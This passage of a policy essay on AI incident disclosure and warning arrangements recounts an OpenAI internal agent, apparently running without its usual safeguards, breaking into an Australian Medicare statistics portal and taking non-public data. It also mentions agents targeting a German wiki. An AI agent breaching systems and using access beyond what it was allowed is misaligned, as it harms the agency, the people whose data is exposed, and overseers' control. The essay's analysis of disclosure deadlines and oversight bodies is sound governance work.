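Australia's government waited much longer for a much simpler warning. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament.

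| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in old records and documents it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| News reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

A rule about warnings could have done little to shorten the first stage, because nobody had noticed the breach yet. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Automatic checks on agents' actions would have helped more.

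The second stage is harder to excuse. By August 12 the company had documented the breach, and a private email would have caused it little harm beyond embarrassment. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agent had done, and its email did report that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. But the agency could have been closing the hole during those four weeks. Australia's prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

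The third stage was mostly the government's fault. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 in the morning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. Once ministers' staff knew, some worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Each developer and government should have a named contact for such messages, occasionally test that messages get through, and agree on when to tell the public.

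The same month, OpenAI confirmed another incident only after Reuters reported it. A swarm of agents had targeted a German wiki. Fortune (2026) wrote that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified, because it hurt nobody physically. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California instead of the Australian government. If a 15-day rule had covered the breach and required notice to the victim, the email would have been sent two weeks earlier. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development needs such a deadline even more, because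 there is no victim to complain about the delay.

### Four ways to arrange a warning

A holder could warn people under several kinds of arrangement, all of which would leave some decisions to judgement.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds agreed in advance | A developer has crossed a published line | Developers have a reason to stay just below it |
| A public level on fixed dates | The danger has risen or fallen since the last date | The level may get stuck or change too late |
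| A panel that can overrule the company | Facts the company wanted to withhold | It takes time, and more people see the secrets |
| A protected right to say that something is missing | There is a gap, and what it concerns | Rumours may fill the gap |

IFP supports thresholds for deciding when to shift resources away from risky automated research. It suggests that people who disagree about the future may still agree on a threshold. Someone who thinks runaway progress is impossible loses little by accepting a rule for a situation they don't expect. A threshold would work better for warnings if it were based on a probability rather than a best estimate. Under a rule to give notice when there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would probably have had to give notice in August 2026, even though its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times.

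If the holder published a warning level on fixed dates, each announcement would be routine and wouldn't itself cause alarm. However, the United States used a similar five-colour scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, perhaps because no official wanted to be the one who lowered it before an attack. The government replaced the scale with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire. An AI warning level should also expire unless the holder renews it and gives reasons. If the holder updated the level every three months, a sudden change would take about six weeks on average to show up, so the holder would also need the power to issue extra updates.

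A panel would settle disagreements between a holder and a developer about what the public may know. In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify documents. It has released more information from most of the documents it has ruled on. This suggests that whoever holds a secret shouldn't make the final decision on releasing it, though it doesn't show that agencies are usually wrong, because people tend to appeal the most doubtful refusals. An AI panel would need technical experts with no financial ties to any developer, and a deadline of perhaps two weeks.

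The right to say that something is missing is the easiest of these to introduce, because METR already had it at Anthropic. Using it reveals almost nothing that would help a rival. But if every company redacts something from every report, readers learn nothing about the danger from being told only that information is missing. The holder should also be able to say whether the missing evidence makes the situation look better or worse. Otherwise, as the cryptography episode suggests, people who know only that a secret exists may guess at its contents.

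None of these arrangements will work if a developer can punish the holder for using them. The developer can promise by contract not to end the holder's access because of a warning, but it can later decline to renew the contract. A law could require the developer to keep access open for a year after any warning made in good faith. The law could also let the holder bypass an unhelpful government, much as the IAEA's Board can refer a state to the Security Council without that state's consent.

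Suppose an evaluator reaches its 17% estimate on March 1 and privately tells two named offices the next day. If the offices had 60 days to act or record their reasons for waiting, and a panel then had two weeks to settle the wording of a public statement, the public would hear in mid-May. By then, a developer moving at double its old pace would have made progress that used to take about five months. The evaluator would therefore need the right to take urgent cases to the panel on the first day and get an answer within 48 hours.
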